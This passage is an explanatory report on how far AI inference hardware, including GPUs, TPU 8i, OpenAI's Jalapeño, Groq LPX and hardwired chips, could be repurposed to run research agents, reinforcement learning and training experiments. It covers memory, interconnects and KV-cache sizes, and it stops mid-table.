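# Turning AI Serving Hardware to Internal Research: What Inference Clusters Can and Cannot Run

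## What a serving cluster does and what AI research needs

AI companies run finished models for their customers on serving clusters, which are large groups of specialised chips and ordinary host computers. Every chatbot message and every step of a coding assistant runs on one. The companies also need chips for research, both to run AI models that work as researchers and to train small models to test ideas. If a company turned its serving chips over to its own research, what could they run?

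Leading AI companies use a lot of hardware to serve customers, though probably not most of what they have. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion and that serving customers took less than a third of it, by estimate. For 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference (running trained models) and $4.1 billion on research, which makes inference about 40 per cent of the combined total. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 2025 split was roughly even. It also puts OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and half of that is about 870,000.

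Figures for the whole industry are much less reliable than the company accounts. The two-thirds figure in Knight's *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment* (2026) comes from a sales executive at Positron, which makes inference hardware. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* projects that inference will overtake training only by 2030. The company accounts still call for two cautions. Research budgets include plenty of inference, so research compute is not the same as training compute. Cloud companies also host some of the serving. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts that part at roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's total compute in 2025, and warns that developers may lack the operational control to move such capacity to research.

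### Chips, memory and links

An accelerator is a chip that specialises in multiplying matrices, the operation that makes up nearly all of a neural network's arithmetic. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Nvidia's H100 can perform up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its main memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the processor. The H100 can hold 80 gigabytes of data in HBM (its capacity) and read it at about 3.35 terabytes a second (its bandwidth).

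Large models don't fit on one accelerator, so the links between accelerators matter too. A scale-up domain is a set of accelerators connected by the fastest links. It may be eight GPUs in one server, 72 in a rack, or a larger pod of TPUs. The scale-out network connects servers, racks or pods within a data centre, and typically gives each chip about a tenth of the bandwidth it has inside the domain. Two clusters with the same number and type of chips can have very different links.

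### From a prompt to an answer

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a recipe for combining them with text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass is one run through the recipe, from input to a prediction of the next token, and serving consists only of forward passes.

A model answers a prompt in two phases. In prefill, the accelerator processes the whole prompt in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. To avoid recomputing the attention keys and values for every earlier token, the software stores them in the KV cache, which grows with the length of the conversation.

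Decode uses a chip's memory bandwidth much more heavily than its arithmetic units. An H100 running a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each has to read all 70 gigabytes of weights from HBM to produce a single token for a single user. The read takes about 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic, at two operations per parameter, would take about 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate. The arithmetic units would therefore sit idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by decoding for many users at once, since one reading of the weights can then yield a token for each of them. Even so, someone who buys hardware mainly for decode will care about memory bandwidth well before peak arithmetic.

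Quantization helps for the same reason. It means storing or computing a model's numbers with 8 or 4 bits instead of the usual 16. A 4-bit copy takes a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit copy and a quarter of the time to read, but it is usually somewhat less accurate.

### What training adds

A training step starts with the same forward pass. The software then measures how wrong the prediction was and works backwards through the model to find how a small change in each weight would affect the error. This calculation is the backward pass, and the values it produces are the gradients. An optimizer then uses them to adjust the weights. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* puts the compute for a backward pass at about twice that of a forward pass, so training on a token takes roughly three times as much compute as serving it.

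Memory rises far more than threefold. The standard accounting comes from *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses it. It assumes Adam, a very common optimizer, and mixed-precision training, in which the fast arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers while the optimizer works from 32-bit copies. The optimizer needs the 32-bit copies because rounding to 16 bits would erase many small updates. For every weight, Adam also keeps a running average of recent gradients (momentum) and a running measure of how much they vary (variance). The table adds up the memory for a model with 8 billion parameters.

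| What memory must hold | Bytes per parameter | 8-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam momentum, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam variance, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB |
| **Training state, total** | **16** | **128 GB** |
| Serving, 16-bit weights | 2 | 16 GB |
| Serving, 8-bit weights | 1 | 8 GB |
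| Serving, 4-bit weights | 0.5 | 4 GB |

Training therefore needs 8 to 32 times as much memory per parameter as storing the weights for serving. If it held nothing else, an 80-gigabyte H100 could fit the 4-bit weights of a 160-billion-parameter model, but the training state of only a 5-billion-parameter model.

In practice the limit for training is lower, because the backward pass also needs the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass. Serving can discard most of these as it goes. Rajbhandari and colleagues describe a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens at a time. Its training state takes 24 gigabytes and its activations about 60. Recomputing activations during the backward pass, instead of keeping them all, reduces their memory to about 8 gigabytes but requires about a third more computation.

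None of this rules out training on serving hardware, because the training state can be split across chips. *ZeRO* describes a method that divides the weights, gradients and optimizer values into slices and gives each accelerator one slice. A trillion-parameter model needs 16 terabytes of training state, or 16 gigabytes on each of 1,024 GPUs. Splitting the state this way requires about 50 per cent more communication than ordinary data-parallel training, where every chip holds a full copy of the model.

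A shortage of memory therefore puts more load on the links between chips, which may be too slow to carry it. Rajbhandari and colleagues spread a 40-billion-parameter model over two servers using an older method that splits each layer's arithmetic between chips, and each GPU reached less than 5 per cent of its peak speed. Those GPUs were Nvidia V100s, which are now several generations old, and networks have improved a lot since, but engineers still usually keep the heaviest traffic inside the scale-up domain.

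### Three kinds of research work

A research agent is a model that works in a loop with tools, writing code, launching experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next. For the accelerators this work is inference, so a cluster that serves a company's model to customers can also run the same model as an agent, though agents tend to build up long contexts and need ordinary computers to run their code.

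Reinforcement learning mixes inference with training. The model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and a program or another model scores them. A training step then makes the successful behaviour more likely. Generating rollouts is inference and usually takes most of the accelerator time. Each training step needs the full training state, and the new weights must then be sent to the machines that generate the next rollouts.

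Training experiments update a model's weights to test an idea, such as a new data mixture or a change to the architecture. Each is usually far smaller than the run that makes a flagship model, but labs run a great many of them. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, compared with 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute that year, so about $4.5 billion went to other work. A serving cluster that is useless for a flagship run could therefore still handle a good part of researchers' daily work.

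Serving clusters already suit agents, so they would meet the needs of AI research if agents alone were enough. The best evidence on whether they are comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that measures how well agents use experimental compute. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second, fixed agent writes the code and runs it on a single H100. Each attempt gets 40 hours of GPU time, and the eight tasks include curating training data and fine-tuning models. The main score is a compute multiplier, which is the GPU time the best human expert's attempt needed to reach a given result divided by the GPU time the model needed. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

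Jaffe and Sherburn define skill as a multiplier on compute, so an agent with twice the skill gets twice as much out of each GPU-hour but still gets nothing without GPU-hours. That result is partly an artefact of the definition, so their tests of whether thinking can replace experiments are more informative. In one, they made Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had generated at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Its compute efficiency was 1.38 times as high as in the ordinary setup, for 53 per cent more total cost, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no gain. They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. Models have closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess (that the last score will repeat) and the minimum error that random noise allows. An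 agent that could predict results perfectly wouldn't need to run experiments, but current agents are a long way from that. If a company converted its serving fleet into agents and left them no compute for experiments, they would probably stall fairly soon.

The benchmark's costs also give a rough idea of how a converted fleet might divide its time between model calls and experiments. When Opus 4.8 did both the planning and the coding, its model calls cost an average of $101 a run. Forty GPU-hours at the benchmark's rate of $2.50 cost $100, so each dollar of experiment came with about a dollar of inference. This ratio is weak evidence, because customer prices for model calls include a margin and frontier experiments use far more than one GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn list the single H100 as a reason to doubt that their tasks represent frontier work.

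### Measuring fungibility

On its earnings call for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, Microsoft told investors that it was building a "fungible fleet" that spans everything from pre-training to inference. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) instead emphasizes that frontier training, high-volume inference and always-on agents place different demands on chips, software, networks, power and latency, and presents measured results for Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designed for inference. Both accounts can be right, because how fungible hardware is depends on the job.

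Economic analyses tend to skip this step. In its older piece on allocation, Epoch AI argued that a developer should use similar amounts of compute for training and inference. A developer can often train a model with ten times as much compute and then get the same quality from a tenth of the inference compute. If it was using 1 unit for training and 100 for inference, it could switch to 10 and 10, cutting the total from 101 to 20. The argument holds "assuming they can flexibly balance compute" between the two. That assumption is mild for a company that has yet to order its chips, but it needs checking for chips already installed and serving customers. OpenAI's roughly even split doesn't show that such chips can do both jobs, since a company can reach an even split by buying two quite different kinds of cluster.

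Testing the assumption requires two quantities, each estimated separately for agents, reinforcement learning and training experiments. The conversion ratio is the amount of useful research done per hour on serving hardware, divided by the amount that would be done on hardware of the same rated capacity if the company had chosen it for that research. The ratio is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the job won't run, perhaps because the training state doesn't fit or the chip can't perform a backward pass. The switching time is the delay between the decision to take hardware away from customers and the first useful research on it.

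The ratio and the switching time together determine how much research a company gets from borrowed hardware. Suppose training experiments run at a ratio of 0.6, and the company can spare some hardware for eight quiet hours a night but loses an hour switching in each direction. The remaining six hours at 0.6 give 3.6 hours' worth of research, or 45 per cent of the eight hours available. If the company kept the hardware on research for a month, almost all of the loss would come from the ratio.

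Published fleet sizes don't give either number. Epoch AI converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their rated speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which is reasonable for sizing a fleet but leaves out memory and the links between chips. By this count, 1 per cent of the serving half of OpenAI's 2025 fleet could run more than 5,000 experiments of *TasteVal*'s size a day. Whether it really could depends on what the count omits. The omissions make a large difference even for inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

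## The chips: from general GPUs to inference-only processors

Counting a fleet in H100-equivalents treats every chip as a bigger or smaller H100. That was a fair simplification while AI companies served customers on the same GPUs they used for training, but they are now buying chips designed mainly or only for inference. These range from chips that can probably train nearly as well as a GPU to chips that can't change any of the weights of the model they run.

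A chip needs four things to carry out a training step. The first is memory that it can rewrite at every step and that has room for the training state, which takes about 16 bytes per parameter. The second is 32-bit arithmetic for the optimizer, along with fast low-precision arithmetic for the rest. The third, when several chips share a run, is support for collective operations, in which the chips add up their gradients and exchange slices of the weights. The fourth is software for the backward pass. Every operation in the model needs a kernel (a small program tuned to the chip) that computes its gradient, as well as one that computes its output.

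Software is the one part a company can add after buying the chip. Its programmers can't add memory, but they can write a missing backward pass if they have enough time, and coding agents have shortened that work a lot. Makers who call a product an inference chip rarely say whether it lacks the hardware for training or only the software.

### General GPUs and the earlier TPUs

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have everything a training step needs. Turing Post explains that a model on a GPU is software, so a company can swap one model for another on the same hardware. PyTorch, the framework most researchers use, derives the backward pass automatically and calls existing kernels. Memory is rarely a problem for small experiments. Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, has 288 GB of HBM, which could hold the training state of an 18-billion-parameter model. A rack of 72 has about 20.7 TB, enough for 1.3 trillion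 parameters before activations. NVIDIA (2026) markets this rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, for both training and inference. If a company serves its customers on GPUs like these, there is no reason to expect the chip itself to reduce the conversion ratio below 1. Any loss has to come from elsewhere, such as the network or the host computers.

Google's TPUs from the second generation to the seventh, Ironwood, belong in the same class. Ironwood shows that marketing a chip for inference is weak evidence that it can't train. Google introduced it as the first TPU specifically for inference, but Turing Post notes that Google's documentation also lists large-scale training among its uses. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to more than a million TPUs of this generation and uses them mainly for training.

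### Google's split: TPU 8t and TPU 8i

In April 2026, Google announced its eighth generation of TPUs, which it split into a training chip (8t) and a serving chip (8i). *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the specifications below. The last row follows from the HBM figures.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main purpose | Large-scale pre-training | Sampling, serving and reasoning |
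| Peak 4-bit arithmetic | 12.6 petaFLOPS | 10.1 petaFLOPS |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| Memory on the processor itself | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Largest pod | 9,600 chips | Up to 1,152 chips, 1,024 of them active |
| Links within the pod | 3D torus | Boardfly |
| Largest training state on one chip | 13.5 billion parameters | 18 billion parameters |

(A petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second.)

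In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat explains why Google designed separate chips for training and inference. Because hardware takes much longer to develop than software, Google had to guess its customers' needs several years ahead, and it expected demand for inference to grow enough to justify a separate chip. Training a large model requires a lot of arithmetic and many chips working as one, while serving agents depends more on low latency. An agent makes many model calls in sequence, so small delays add up over a task. More memory bandwidth and faster communication across the pod reduce those delays.

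This is why the two chips have different links. In a torus, each chip connects to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. With 1,024 chips, a message may need up to 16 hops. Boardfly adds direct links between distant groups of chips, which reduces the maximum to seven. Gupta and Mugazambi point out that a torus suits the neighbour-to-neighbour traffic of dense training. Mixture-of-experts models benefit more from fewer hops, because they send each token to a few of many sub-networks, which may be on any chip in the pod. Google says the 8i delivers up to 80 per cent more inference per dollar than Ironwood, and the 8t up to 2.7 times as much training per dollar.

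Vahdat also says that "both chips can run various workloads", and the specifications support this. The 8i has more memory than the training chip. JAX, PyTorch and Keras code that runs on Ironwood also runs on both chips. Ibarra and colleagues describe TorchTPU, new software that makes TPUs behave like native PyTorch devices and supports DDP and FSDP2, PyTorch's standard tools for splitting a training run across chips.

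The SparseCore, a small unit for irregular memory access, is the only hardware missing from the 8i that might matter. Ironwood and the 8t both have it. On Ironwood, it can also take over some collective operations from the main cores. When Google's engineers moved one of these operations onto the SparseCores, serving throughput rose by 4.1 to 14.2 per cent. Training without SparseCores might lose a similar amount of throughput, though the 8i has a new engine for combining results across cores.

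A chip's peak is the rate at which its arithmetic units would work if they never waited for data and every matrix had a convenient shape. The ratio of the 8i's peak to the 8t's (10.1 to 12.6, or about 0.8) is therefore not a reliable estimate of their relative training speed. Ibarra and colleagues give an example of how far real work can fall short of the peak. Ironwood multiplies matrices on a grid of 256 by 256 cells. A model whose attention heads are 128 numbers wide can use at most half of that grid for its attention multiplications, and a model with heads of 64 at most a quarter.

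The figures in the table are also 4-bit peaks, but training commonly uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Sources differ even on the 4-bit peak of a single chip. Turing Post gives Rubin 50 petaFLOPS for inference, while *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives 17.5 petaFLOPS per compute die, or 35 for the GPU's two dies.

A measured ratio could be above or below 0.8. The Adam optimizer does very little arithmetic on each number it reads, so its speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, which is about 1.3 times as high on the 8i as on the 8t. Google's two launch posts compare the 8t with Ironwood on training and the 8i with Ironwood on inference, but they don't compare the 8i with the 8t on training.

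The conversion ratio compares hardware of equal rated capacity, so the 0.8, which compares single chips, does not affect it. Ten TPU 8i chips have the same combined peak as eight TPU 8t chips, but more HBM (2,880 GB against 1,728 GB). The conversion ratio of a TPU 8i is therefore probably not far below 1 for an experiment that fits on a few chips. This estimate does not apply to a run that needs thousands of linked chips, because the 8i has a smaller pod.

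### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño is the hardest chip to classify. OpenAI (2026) announced it in June as a blank-slate design for language-model inference, "not a general-purpose accelerator". Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* reports that OpenAI didn't design it to train new models and so still depends heavily on Nvidia and other suppliers. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) calls it a "balanced and fungible accelerator", but "fungible" there means that one chip can do both prefill and decode. OpenAI plans to keep deploying chips from Nvidia and others for training and inference.

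On paper, OpenAI's Jalapeño looks like a chip that could train models. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists a peak of 13.4 petaFLOPS at 4 bits, which is higher than the TPU 8t's, along with 216 GiB (232 GB) of HBM, 15.4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and a 700-watt power rating. One Jalapeño could hold the training state of a 14-billion-parameter model, and a rack of 128 could hold that of a model with about 1.9 trillion parameters.

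The links are also fast enough. Each chip can send 600 gigabytes a second to the others in its rack, and another 200 to a wider group of 2,048 chips. If every chip in a rack trains its own full copy of an 8-billion-parameter model, each must send about 32 GB to average its 16 GB of gradients with the rest. At full speed, this takes about a twentieth of a second.

It is less certain how well the chip handles the precisions used in training. Shan and colleagues report that it has vector cores for 32-bit arithmetic, which an optimizer needs. Its matrix engine uses MXFP formats, in which a block of low-precision numbers shares one scale factor. OpenAI's engineers also mentioned an improved multiplier for BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, so the chip seems to have some 16-bit hardware. However, the peak speed they presented was for 4-bit arithmetic, and a chip that is fast at that precision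 can still be slow at 16 bits.

Jalapeño clearly lacks training software. OpenAI's engineers showed visitors from SemiAnalysis, a hardware research firm, several programs running on the chip that were unrelated to language models: the video game Doom at 36 frames a second, a 32-bit fluid simulation and an interactive light display. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had written them. Doom shows little more than that the chip can run ordinary programs. The fluid simulation is more relevant to training because it repeatedly updates a grid of 32-bit numbers, much as an optimizer updates weights. Neither demonstration included a backward pass or showed how efficiently the chip would train models.

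To train on Jalapeño, OpenAI would need backward kernels for attention, the expert layers and everything else in the model, plus an optimizer and the code to coordinate them across chips. OpenAI writes Jalapeño kernels almost like assembly code, some of them about 3,000 lines long, and each new model family needs new ones. But the company reports that Codex helped its team bring three open-weight models, none of them in the chip's original production plan, to high performance within two months. Shan and colleagues add that OpenAI had no kernels for the type of attention in DeepSeek's models until it ran their benchmark, and that Codex then wrote them without help from the kernel engineers. Given that record, a working backward pass for one fixed architecture might take weeks or a few months.

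Research on architectures would be harder to support on Jalapeño, because every variant could need its own forward and backward kernels. The chip would be better suited to experiments that keep the architecture fixed and vary the data or the training method. The hardware could probably run these experiments, but nobody has demonstrated the software for them.

#### Why OpenAI kept one pool

Many operators run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, each tuned to its phase. OpenAI kept a single uniform pool because its workload keeps changing. The length of prompts and answers, the number of simultaneous users and the share of each prompt already in the cache all shift during the day. With separate pools, a surge in prefill leaves decode chips idle but still drawing power while requests wait for prefill chips. The operator also has to send each KV cache from one pool to the other. Shan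 and colleagues accept that separate pools can still work better where demand is large, stable and predictable.

The same argument counts against buying a chip that can't train, at least for a company whose need for training rises and falls. The advantage of such a chip is efficiency. On three public models, OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as on Nvidia's Blackwell systems, the generation before Rubin. OpenAI supplied these numbers, but SemiAnalysis staff watched the benchmark runs in its lab. Work per watt matters to OpenAI because data-centre power limits it more than money or floor space does.

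Suppose a general chip does one unit of inference or one unit of training per watt, and a specialised chip does 1.7 units of inference and no training. If a company wants its chips to spend a share *s* of their time on training, the specialised chip averages 1.7 × (1 − *s*) units per watt, which is more than the general chip's 1 as long as *s* is below 41 per cent. With OpenAI's range of 1.5 to 1.9, the threshold falls between 33 and 47 per cent. So a company that mostly serves customers can have good reason to buy chips that it can never switch to training. If it wrote a backward pass and got half a unit of training per watt from the specialised chip, the threshold would rise from 41 to 58 per cent.

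### Rubin CPX, a prefill chip that Nvidia withdrew

In 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a GPU for prefill alone. Prefill needs arithmetic more than memory bandwidth, so the design used 128 GB of GDDR7, which is cheaper and slower than the HBM it replaced. The chip is not on sale. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) noted its absence from Nvidia's keynote in March 2026. Nvidia vice president Ian Buck confirmed in a press session, transcribed in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026), that "we've pulled CPX" so that the company could concentrate on decode. He said existing GPUs are good enough for prefill in the meantime, and operators who want it faster can add more of them. Buck still thought CPX was a good idea for the next generation, and Zuhair, in *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap*, reports that it may return in 2028.

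A prefill chip would probably be easier to adapt for training than a decode chip, because prefill closely resembles the forward pass of a training step. Both process many tokens in parallel. As a GPU, Rubin CPX would presumably have run much of Nvidia's existing training software. But its 128 GB of memory would have held exactly the training state of an 8-billion-parameter model, with no room for activations, and its slower memory would have lengthened every optimizer update.

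### Groq 3 LPX, with its weights in on-chip memory

Nvidia replaced CPX in its plans with a product that uses technology licensed from the chip designer Groq for $20 billion. A Groq chip stores weights in SRAM, very fast memory on the processor. SRAM takes up far more silicon per byte than HBM does, so each Groq 3 chip has only 500 megabytes of it, but the chip can read it at 150 terabytes a second. That speed is ideal for decode, and Nvidia reports 3,400 tokens a second from a 31-billion-parameter model with a 100,000-token context.

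NVIDIA's product page lists 256 chips and 128 GB of SRAM per LPX rack. DeepSeek R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, takes up about 336 GB at 4 bits per weight, so its weights would fit in 3 racks, not counting any KV cache. The current chip lacks 4-bit arithmetic, and storing the weights at 8 bits instead would take 6 racks. The model's 10.7 TB training state would take 84 racks, or about 21,500 chips. The table shows what holding the same training state would take on other hardware.

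| Chip | Fast memory per chip | Chips needed for 10.7 TB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 80 GB | 135 |
| TPU 8t | 216 GB | 50 |
| Jalapeño | 232 GB | 47 |
| TPU 8i or Rubin | 288 GB | 38 |
| Groq 3 | 0.5 GB | 21,472 |

An LPX rack also has 12 terabytes of ordinary DDR5 memory, enough in principle to hold the whole training state, but access to it is slow. According to Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, the Groq chips reach this memory only through FPGAs, reprogrammable chips that work here as adapters, and each Groq chip has a single link of 100 gigabits a second to its adapter. That is 12.5 gigabytes a second, 12,000 times slower than the chip's SRAM. The links across the whole rack total 3.2 terabytes a second, so one pass over the training state would take at least 3.4 seconds. A rack of Jalapeños could read the same amount from HBM in about 5 milliseconds. An operator could perhaps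 train a large model using the DDR5, but very slowly.

The main obstacle to training on Groq's chip is its small memory capacity. A single chip's SRAM could hold the training state of a model with only 31 million parameters. A full rack could hold the state for 8 billion parameters but would have no room left for activations, and someone would still have to write the training software. Chips that rely on SRAM can still be suited to training. Cerebras builds a wafer-sized chip with 44 GB of it, and Turing Post notes that people discuss that chip more often for training than for inference. Groq's unusual way of running programs is not an obvious barrier either. Its compiler fixes the timing of every instruction in advance, which works best when the computation never varies, and a training step for an ordinary dense model repeats the same operations each time. Groq's chip has both matrix and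 vector units, with a peak of 1.2 petaFLOPS at 8 bits, about 60 per cent of an H100's.

Nvidia expects customers to pair LPX racks with ordinary Rubin GPUs. The GPUs handle attention and keep the KV cache, while the Groq chips process the expert layers. Buck said that two LPX racks and one Vera Rubin rack can do work that would take dozens of LPX racks without GPUs. A company that switched such a cluster to research could train on the GPU rack and use the Groq chips to speed up its research agents.

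### Chips with a model built in

The Canadian company Taalas gives up the most flexibility. Its HC1 chip has a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, wired into the silicon. Bajic reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip generates 17,000 tokens a second for each user, nearly ten times the previous best for that model, and needs no HBM. The weights are fixed in read-only memory during manufacture. Some are stored at 3 bits and others at 6, which lowers answer quality somewhat.

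The HC1's silicon rules out ordinary training because an optimizer has to change the weights, and software can't change weights that are fixed in the hardware. The chip does have some SRAM for the KV cache and for low-rank adapters (LoRAs), small sets of extra weights that modify a model's behaviour. A company could train adapters on other hardware and load them onto the chip. Training them on the HC1 itself would require sending gradients backwards through the fixed weights, and Bajic doesn't list that among the chip's functions.

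Such a chip can run research agents only if its built-in model is good enough to do research, and Llama 3.1 8B isn't. Taalas can make a chip for a new model in about two months because it changes only two metal layers of a finished design. Larger models need many chips. Turing Post quotes Bajic's estimate that a model the size of DeepSeek R1 would take about 30 separate designs, for a customer willing to commit to that model for a year. Taalas plans to put a frontier model on its second-generation chips this winter. AMD (2026) agreed in August to acquire Taalas and intends to combine its technology with AMD's GPUs.

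Google has reportedly considered the same idea and backed away from it. Woo and Liu's *Google Plans New 'Frozen' Chip to Run Its AI Models* reports that the company is developing a server chip with the blueprint of its Gemini model built in. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip*, the original proposal would have fixed Gemini's weights too, but Google dropped it because a chip tied to one version of a model would be useful for too short a time. The current design fixes parts of the architecture and leaves the weights updatable. Google's engineers project six to ten times as many tokens per unit of power as the newest TPUs, with deployment in 2028 at the earliest. Google hasn't confirmed the project.

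Updatable weights would let Google load each new Gemini onto the chip, so the chip could run current research agents for as long as the architecture stayed the same. It still couldn't train models, because training also requires memory for gradients and optimizer values, and circuits that can run the backward pass. Even with those additions, researchers could test only ideas that don't change the fixed parts of the architecture.

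### What the fleets contain

Public data suggest that chips that can't train models are still a small share of what AI companies own. Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales cover Nvidia and AMD GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia, and chips from the Chinese makers Huawei and Cambricon. Most of the capacity in these estimates can train. The clearest exception is Inferentia, which Amazon built to run inference more cheaply. Google owned the most computing capacity at the end of 2025, mainly in TPUs. The estimates are inconclusive because they leave out Groq and Taalas, but the newest inference chips had not yet shipped. Groq 3 LPX went into full production only in August 2026, with the cloud company Nebius as its first adopter, and OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño that month.

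Few production volumes are available for 2027, though there are dates. Shan and colleagues expect Jalapeño production to grow gradually through the year, with most output near the end. OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts of Jalapeño chips. A rack of 128 chips and its host computers draw about 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would power about 80,000 chips. If Jalapeño is half as fast at 8 bits as at 4, which is usual for GPUs, those chips would equal about 270,000 H100s, or 16 per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Their share of the 2027 fleet will be smaller if OpenAI keeps buying other chips as planned. Rubin CPX and Google's frozen chip won't arrive before 2028, if they arrive at all. The TPU 8i will probably be the most common new inference chip in 2027, given how many TPUs Google builds, and it also has the clearest path to use in training.

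## Running research agents: memory, long contexts and host computers

Running agents is the easiest research use of a serving cluster, because their model calls are ordinary inference. If customers already use the model, its weights are in memory and engineers have tuned the software, so the company only has to send different requests. For the accelerators themselves, the conversion ratio should be close to 1.

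*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agents now dominate production inference. A cluster that serves a coding assistant all day already runs agents, so it needs few changes to run research agents. A cluster set up for short chats may have too little memory for long contexts and too few CPUs to run the agents' code.

Research agents are easier to serve than customers in one respect, because nobody is waiting for each reply. An operator who can accept longer waits can use settings that slow each agent but raise the chips' total output.

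### What agents send to the model

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 4,300 sessions that 43 developers ran in Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The developers were doing computer systems research, so their sessions are fairly close to the work an AI company's own agents would do. In the median call, the model received about 119,000 tokens of earlier context and 875 new tokens, and wrote 214 tokens.

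The input is so long because a model retains no memory between calls, so the agent's software has to supply the whole history each time, including the instructions, the files the agent has read and the output of its commands. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a production session in which the model took in 166,721 tokens at step 261 and wrote 151. When a context gets too long, the software has the model summarize it and continues from the summary. Of the 3,170 such summaries recorded in the paper, 99 per cent shortened the context by more than 70 per cent.

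The sessions in AgentX, a benchmark from SemiAnalysis, look similar. The median call has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, and the median pause between calls is 3.84 seconds. A common older benchmark uses 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, with no pauses or history.

### How much memory a context takes

The size of the KV cache per token is:

**2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number**

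For each token, every layer stores a key and a value for each key-value head. A head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value contains. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, so at 2 bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes.

DeepSeek-V3 uses a compressed form of attention. For each token, every layer stores one vector of 576 numbers, from which the model can recover the keys and values for all its attention heads. With 61 layers and 2 bytes per number, that comes to 70,272 bytes per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the per-token figures below.

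| Model | KV cache per token | 200,000-token context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 103 GB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 328 KB | 66 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 14 GB |

All three models have official limits of about 128,000 tokens, so the last column stands in for newer models with similar attention.

Some newer models need far less memory for their cache. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a cache about 2 per cent the size of a common uncompressed design when the context is a million tokens long. That works out at about 82 bytes per token in each layer, compared with 1,152 in DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compresses the cache further, partly to make long-running agents cheaper. Leading American companies don't publish equivalent figures for their models, so any estimate of how many agents they could run is uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

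### How many agents fit on eight chips

Eight chips with 288 GB of HBM each, as on the TPU 8i, hold 2,304 GB. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take 671 GB at 8 bits each, which leaves about 1,600 GB for KV caches after a small allowance for working space. If the KV cache takes 70 KB per token, a 200,000-token context takes 14 GB, and the chips have room for 113 agents with contexts of that length. At 516 KB per token, the number falls to 15.

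Longer contexts also reduce total output, because fewer agents fit in memory. To produce the next token for every agent, the chips have to read the weights and all the caches. When the memory is full, that is about 2,270 GB, which takes 33 milliseconds to read at the TPU 8i's bandwidth. Each agent therefore gets at most 30 tokens a second, however many agents share the memory.

| Context length (tokens) | Agents at 70 KB per token | Their maximum total output | Agents at 516 KB per token |
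| --- | --- | --- | --- |
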